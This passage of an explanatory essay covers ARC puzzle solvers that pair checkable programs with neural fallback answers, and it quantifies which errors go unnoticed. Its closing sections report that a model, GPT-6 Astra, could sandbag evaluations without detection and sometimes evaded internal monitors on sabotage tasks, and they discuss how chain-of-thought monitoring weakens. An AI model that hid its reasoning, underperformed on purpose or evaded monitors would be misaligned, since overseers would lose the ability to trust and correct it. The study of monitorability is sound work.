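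If no exact program exists, neither of those will recover the loss. Li and colleagues suggest writing programs in a language whose basic operations are trained networks. Such a program might contain the line `if looks_horizontal(shape)`, where `looks_horizontal` is a network. A reader could see where the program relies on the network's judgement and check the rest. But by Rocha and colleagues' reasoning, any answer that depends on that line inherits the network's mistakes, so the policy would have to specify whether such a program counts as a written rule.

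Rocha and colleagues point out another drawback, which is that a system that answers only when it has a rule will give no answer in many cases where a direct prediction would have been right. Benchmarks score a missing answer and a wrong answer alike as zero, but in real use a missing answer can be much better, provided that somebody is there to take the case. Li and colleagues' rule-writer solved 38% of the puzzles, so using it this way could have meant passing more than half of them to a person.

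## What stays unchecked in a system that writes rules where it can?

Few builders of ARC systems accept leaving many puzzles unanswered. Li and colleagues had their combined system try rules first and use a direct prediction only when no program passed the check against the puzzle's examples. They chose this order because the check shows when the rule search has failed, while a direct predictor always gives an answer, with no signal of failure. According to Chollet and colleagues, by the end of 2024 every top ARC score came from combining the two methods, and the best entries that used only one scored about 40%.

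Combining rules with direct predictions solves more puzzles, but people can check only the answers that come with a rule. The rest are for tasks where the search for a rule failed, so an operator who carefully reads every rule learns nothing about those tasks.

### How many errors come from the fallback?

A short sum shows how much this matters. It needs four numbers:

- c is the coverage, the share of tasks with a rule that passes the example check.
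- e is the share of those rules that give a wrong answer.
- r is the share of the wrong rules that a reader catches.
- d is the share of fallback answers that are wrong.

The share of all tasks that end in an error nobody notices is then

```
c × e × (1 − r) + (1 − c) × d
```

Suppose the system handles 10,000 tasks, with c = 0.5, e = 0.09, r = 0.5 and d = 0.6. It finds rules for 5,000 tasks, and 450 of those rules are wrong. Readers catch 225 of the wrong rules and miss 225. The fallback answers the remaining 5,000 tasks and gets 3,000 wrong. In total, 3,225 errors go undetected (0.3225 of all tasks), and 93% of them come from the fallback.

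These numbers are illustrative. The value of e matches the false-positive rate that Li and colleagues measured, though their rate is a share of programs, not tasks. The other three values are invented. The table changes one value at a time.

| Change | Undetected errors in 10,000 tasks | Share from the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,225 | 93% |
| Nobody reads the rules (r = 0) | 3,450 | 87% |
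| Readers catch every wrong rule (r = 1) | 3,000 | 100% |
| Three times as many wrong rules (e = 0.27) | 3,675 | 82% |
| A much better fallback (d = 0.1) | 725 | 69% |
| More coverage (c = 0.8) | 1,560 | 77% |
| Nearly full coverage (c = 0.95) | 728 | 41% |

With the starting values, readers who catch every wrong rule would remove 225 more errors than readers who catch half of them. Catching 7.5% of the fallback's wrong answers would also remove 225 errors. With the other three values fixed, wrong rules cause more undetected errors than the fallback only when coverage is above about 93%.

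In practice the four numbers affect one another. With more search, the system finds rules for more of the easier tasks, so d rises for the tasks left to the fallback. The sum also assumes that a wrong rule does no harm once a reader catches it. If the system replaced the 225 rejected rules with direct predictions, and 60% of those predictions were also wrong, it would add 135 undetected errors.

Measurements show much the same split. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) studies open models small enough to run on the hardware of the ARC-AGI-2 contest. In one test, Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, made one attempt at each of the 172 test inputs in the public evaluation puzzles, writing an answer grid and then a program. Of the 172 programs, 37 passed the example check, and 27 of those gave the right grid for the test input. The system ranked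 passing programs ahead of the directly written grids and solved 50 inputs. Of the 122 it got wrong, at most ten had a passing program, so at least 112 (92%) came with no checked rule to read.

The inputs without a rule were also harder to answer directly. Where a program passed, the grid the model had written just before it was right for at least 18 of 37 inputs. Where no program passed, the grid was right for at most 23 of 135. The model had already trained on correct working for about half of these puzzles, so it might do worse on new ones.

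Coverage can rise quickly with better models. Nguyen and Trinh's strongest system used a larger reasoning model that could run a draft program on the demonstrations, see which cells were wrong, and try once more. On the same 172 inputs, 112 attempts ended with a program that passed, a coverage of 65%, compared with 22% in the earlier test.

### Refusing to answer

An operator can remove the fallback's errors by having the system refuse to answer whenever it has no rule. In the illustrative case, this cuts undetected errors from 3,225 to 225, and about 4.7% of the remaining answers are wrong. It also removes 2,000 correct answers that the fallback would have given.

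Whether refusing is better than answering depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the value of a right one. If refusing does no harm in itself, it is better when the harm is more than (1 − d) / d times the value. For d = 0.6, this ratio is about 0.67, so refusing can make sense even if the harm of a wrong answer is somewhat less than the value of a right one. For d = 0.1, the ratio is 9, so refusing makes sense only if the harm is more than nine times the value. In Nguyen and Trinh's test, refusing would have given up at most 23 right answers and avoided at least 112 wrong ones, a ratio of at most about 0.2.

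Refused tasks still take work if somebody has to handle them, and that person makes mistakes too. The average person gets about 40% of the ARC-AGI-1 validation puzzles wrong. If the 5,000 refused tasks were equally difficult, an average person would make about 2,000 errors on them, compared with the fallback's 3,000.

Nguyen and Trinh's data suggests a middle course of refusing only the fallback answers most likely to be wrong. They gave the original Qwen3.8-27B two attempts at every input, with up to 64,000 tokens of working per attempt. In 168 of the 344 attempts, the model reached the limit and had to answer at once, and only 14 of those answers (8%) were right. In the other 176, it stopped by itself, and 109 answers (62%) were right. Refusing only the forced answers would have avoided 154 wrong answers and lost 14 right ones. Nobody has to read anything to apply this filter, but the remaining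 answers are no easier to check.

### A neural network inside the program

Systems can also combine the two methods within one answer. A program might call a neural network for a single step, as in this version of the bar task:

```
def keep_prominent(grid):
    bar = max(find_bars(grid), key=prominence)
    return draw_only(bar, grid)
```

Here `prominence` is a trained network that gives each bar a score. Most of the checks on a written rule still work. The computer can still run the program on the demonstrations. Property A, that every output cell either matches the input or is black, can still be proved because `draw_only` only erases, whichever bar is kept. Property B, that no input bar is taller than the one kept, would need a proof about the network. A reader of the program knows that the output will contain one of the existing bars but can't tell which.

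The harm to the checks depends on how much the network's answer can change. A direct predictor can return any of 10^20 colourings of a grid with four rows and five columns. On the grids in the bar task, `keep_prominent` can return at most three. But a program can also look like this:

```
def solve(grid):
    return network(grid)
```

A program can be valid Python and still be a direct predictor, so an operator who accepts any answer that comes from a program would accept its answers too. A useful policy would therefore limit what a network may decide, for example by allowing it only to choose from a short list produced by ordinary code.

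Rocha and colleagues classify an answer by what runs when the system produces it. They count the answer as approximate if it depends on weights, however well the system scores, and as exact if it comes from running a program that a search found, even if neural networks did the searching. By that standard, `keep_prominent` has one approximate step.

Training the network on the task's own demonstrations would also weaken the example check. A network can learn to reproduce three demonstrations without learning anything about height, just as a program can pass by having the answers written into it instead of a rule. The builder has to fix the network's weights before the task arrives for the check to remain meaningful. Li and colleagues suggest trained building blocks for programs that would meet this condition, but they say that building them at scale is an open problem.

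### A network that guides the search

A direct predictor can also help find a program without playing any part in running it. *Beyond Either-Or Reasoning* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt, 2025) describes such a system, TIIPS, for tasks that need several steps. One of the paper's examples turns "John Smith" into "J. Smith" and "Ada Lovelace" into "A. Lovelace".

TIIPS has two networks. One can predict the result of the next step for every example, such as "J" and "A". The other writes a single operation to produce those results, such as taking the first letter. TIIPS runs the operation and continues the search from its actual output, even if that differs from the prediction. It first tries to write the whole program without predictions. If that fails, it starts again with a prediction for the first step, then for the first two steps, and so on. It returns a program only if its outputs match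 all the examples, and otherwise reports failure.

A bad prediction in TIIPS can waste an attempt, but it can't become part of the answer. Earlier systems used predictions to fix every intermediate result in advance, so one wrong prediction could ruin the whole attempt. Zenkner and colleagues report that TIIPS beat such systems in three domains, including text editing and list manipulation, and that its programs were closer to the intended ones.

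The finished program contains no network, so people can read it, test it and prove things about it like any other program. Why the network produced this program rather than another stays hidden, as with any program that a network writes.

### A program written after the answer

Qwen3.8-27B didn't write any Python in its 344 attempts at the public puzzles, so Nguyen and Trinh's software starts a Python function after each answer grid and has the model complete it. Another process then runs the function on the demonstrations.

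In the 344 attempts, 98 programs passed the example check, and 76 of those (77.6%) gave the right grid for the test input. With one attempt per input, 27 of 37 (73%) did. About a quarter of the passing programs were wrong, compared with about 9% for Li and colleagues. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because ARC-AGI-2 is harder than ARC-AGI-1 and Li and colleagues counted many programs for each puzzle. But they suggest that the example check is a weaker filter on harder puzzles. In the illustrative sum, a false-positive rate of 27% gives 3,675 undetected errors.

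The programs used for the check made up only 4.5% of the tokens the model generated. The check also improved the answers, since for nine inputs the program was right and the grid before it was wrong. Nguyen and Trinh note that running a program avoids the copying errors that models make in long grids.

Those nine cases also show that such a program isn't a record of how the model produced its grid. Even when the two agree, the program may not explain the grid. In the bar task, a model could choose the 7-coloured bar because it stands on the right and then write `keep_tallest`, which gives the same output. If the operator submits the grid and files the program as its explanation, that explanation may be false. If the system submits the program's own output, it doesn't matter when the model wrote the program or how it arrived at the grid. Nguyen and Trinh's system generally uses the program's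 output when the program passes. In the other 135 of 172 cases, the grid has no passing program to support it.

### The model that wrote the rule

Checking a rule shows whether that rule is acceptable, but gives little information about the next one. Suppose reviewers examine 100 rules from the same model and find no faults. Even if they never miss a fault, up to 3% of the model's rules could be faulty, at 95% confidence. That estimate also assumes future tasks resemble past ones and the model writes the same way whether or not anyone is checking.

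Changes to the model can also affect its rules without anyone noticing. Nguyen and Trinh's larger model consists of many small sub-networks, only a few of which run for each token. They removed 44% of the sub-networks to save memory. The smaller model produced correct grids about as often as the original (80 of 246 attempts, compared with 78). But when it wrote programs from 165 saved pieces of working, 62 of the programs had errors that stopped them from running. Restoring eight sub-networks per layer, most of them chosen for their role in writing code, reduced this to 9 of 165 and raised the share of programs that passed the example check from 16.4% to 29.1%. An operator who tracked only grid accuracy would have missed a large fall in coverage.

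A program can also do things besides return an answer. The example check compares only outputs, so a Python program that draws the right grid but also deletes a file will pass. Nguyen and Trinh run each program in isolation, with limits of ten seconds and one gigabyte of memory. Another remedy is to write the programs in a small language of grid operations that has no instruction for deleting files.

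Neither remedy covers what the model does outside its programs. Suppose an AI agent writes rules for sorting shipments and can also edit the order database. A reviewer could correctly approve every sorting rule while the agent changes an order through the database. An independent checker makes it safe to accept a rule from an untrusted model only if the model has no other way to affect the world. An agent with other tools needs other safeguards, such as narrow permissions, a log of its actions, and a way to find out what it is trying to do.

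### Written working and executable rules

For that last purpose, AI companies rely partly on the chain of thought, the text that reasoning models write before they answer. A monitor, which may be another model, reads this text for signs of intended misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as a promising but imperfect method that will miss some misbehaviour. They warn that it may be fragile and urge developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

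A model's written working can look much like a rule, but it is only evidence about how the model reached its answer. In the bar task, a model might write "the tallest bar survives" and then draw the 7-coloured bar. If someone changed the sentence to "the leftmost bar survives", the model might still draw the 7-coloured bar, because its answer also depends on computation that it never wrote down. A program's code determines its answer, so if someone replaced the middle line of `keep_tallest` with the one from `keep_leftmost`, the program would always draw the 5-coloured bar for that input.

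That evidence gets weaker if a model can reason well without writing anything, or if it can control what its working reveals. For a time, models seemed bad at controlling it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which models had to follow instructions about their working, such as leaving out the word "chromosome" while answering a genetics question. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.3% of cases when the working was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI called the results encouraging, because a model that can't shape its working can't easily use it to mislead a monitor.

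In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the change a "substantial decrease".

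OpenAI notes that these findings come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in its other evaluations. It also found no evidence that the model hides reasoning in text that appears to be about something else. Still, it concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their written reasoning.

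Astra uses a looped design, which repeats some of the network's internal computation before the model writes the next token. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed, mainly because other companies might take the technique further and build models whose reasoning steps people can't see at all. They did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor.

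Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor through their working as they grow more capable. They measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control their working, though they describe both as imperfect substitutes for measuring monitorability. They also found that reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on scores for its attempts, can increase its control over its working. The study that The Decoder describes had found that one form of this training greatly decreased that control, so the effect may depend on the details of the training. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, according to OpenAI's system card for the later model GPT-6.2 Astra, it is better than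 GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

An executable rule doesn't have this weakness, because a model can change what its program does only by changing the code. A false comment or a bad name could still mislead a reader, but it wouldn't affect tests or proofs.

The fallback answers have no such protection. When the fallback is a reasoning model, a reviewer can usually examine only its answer and its working. The working still helps reviewers find ordinary mistakes. In Land's ARC-AGI-2 system, models that read the working behind each candidate grid chose better answers than a majority vote did. OpenAI's findings mostly concern models that testers had told to hide something, whereas a wrong answer to a puzzle usually involves no concealment.

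Declining monitorability therefore matters more for an agent's other actions than for its wrong grids. Monitors can still see those actions. OpenAI says it monitors everything its Astra-class models do inside the company, including their working, and that it has added monitoring wherever outside users let Astra use tools. In the shipping example, a log of database edits would show the changed order even if the agent's working never mentioned it.
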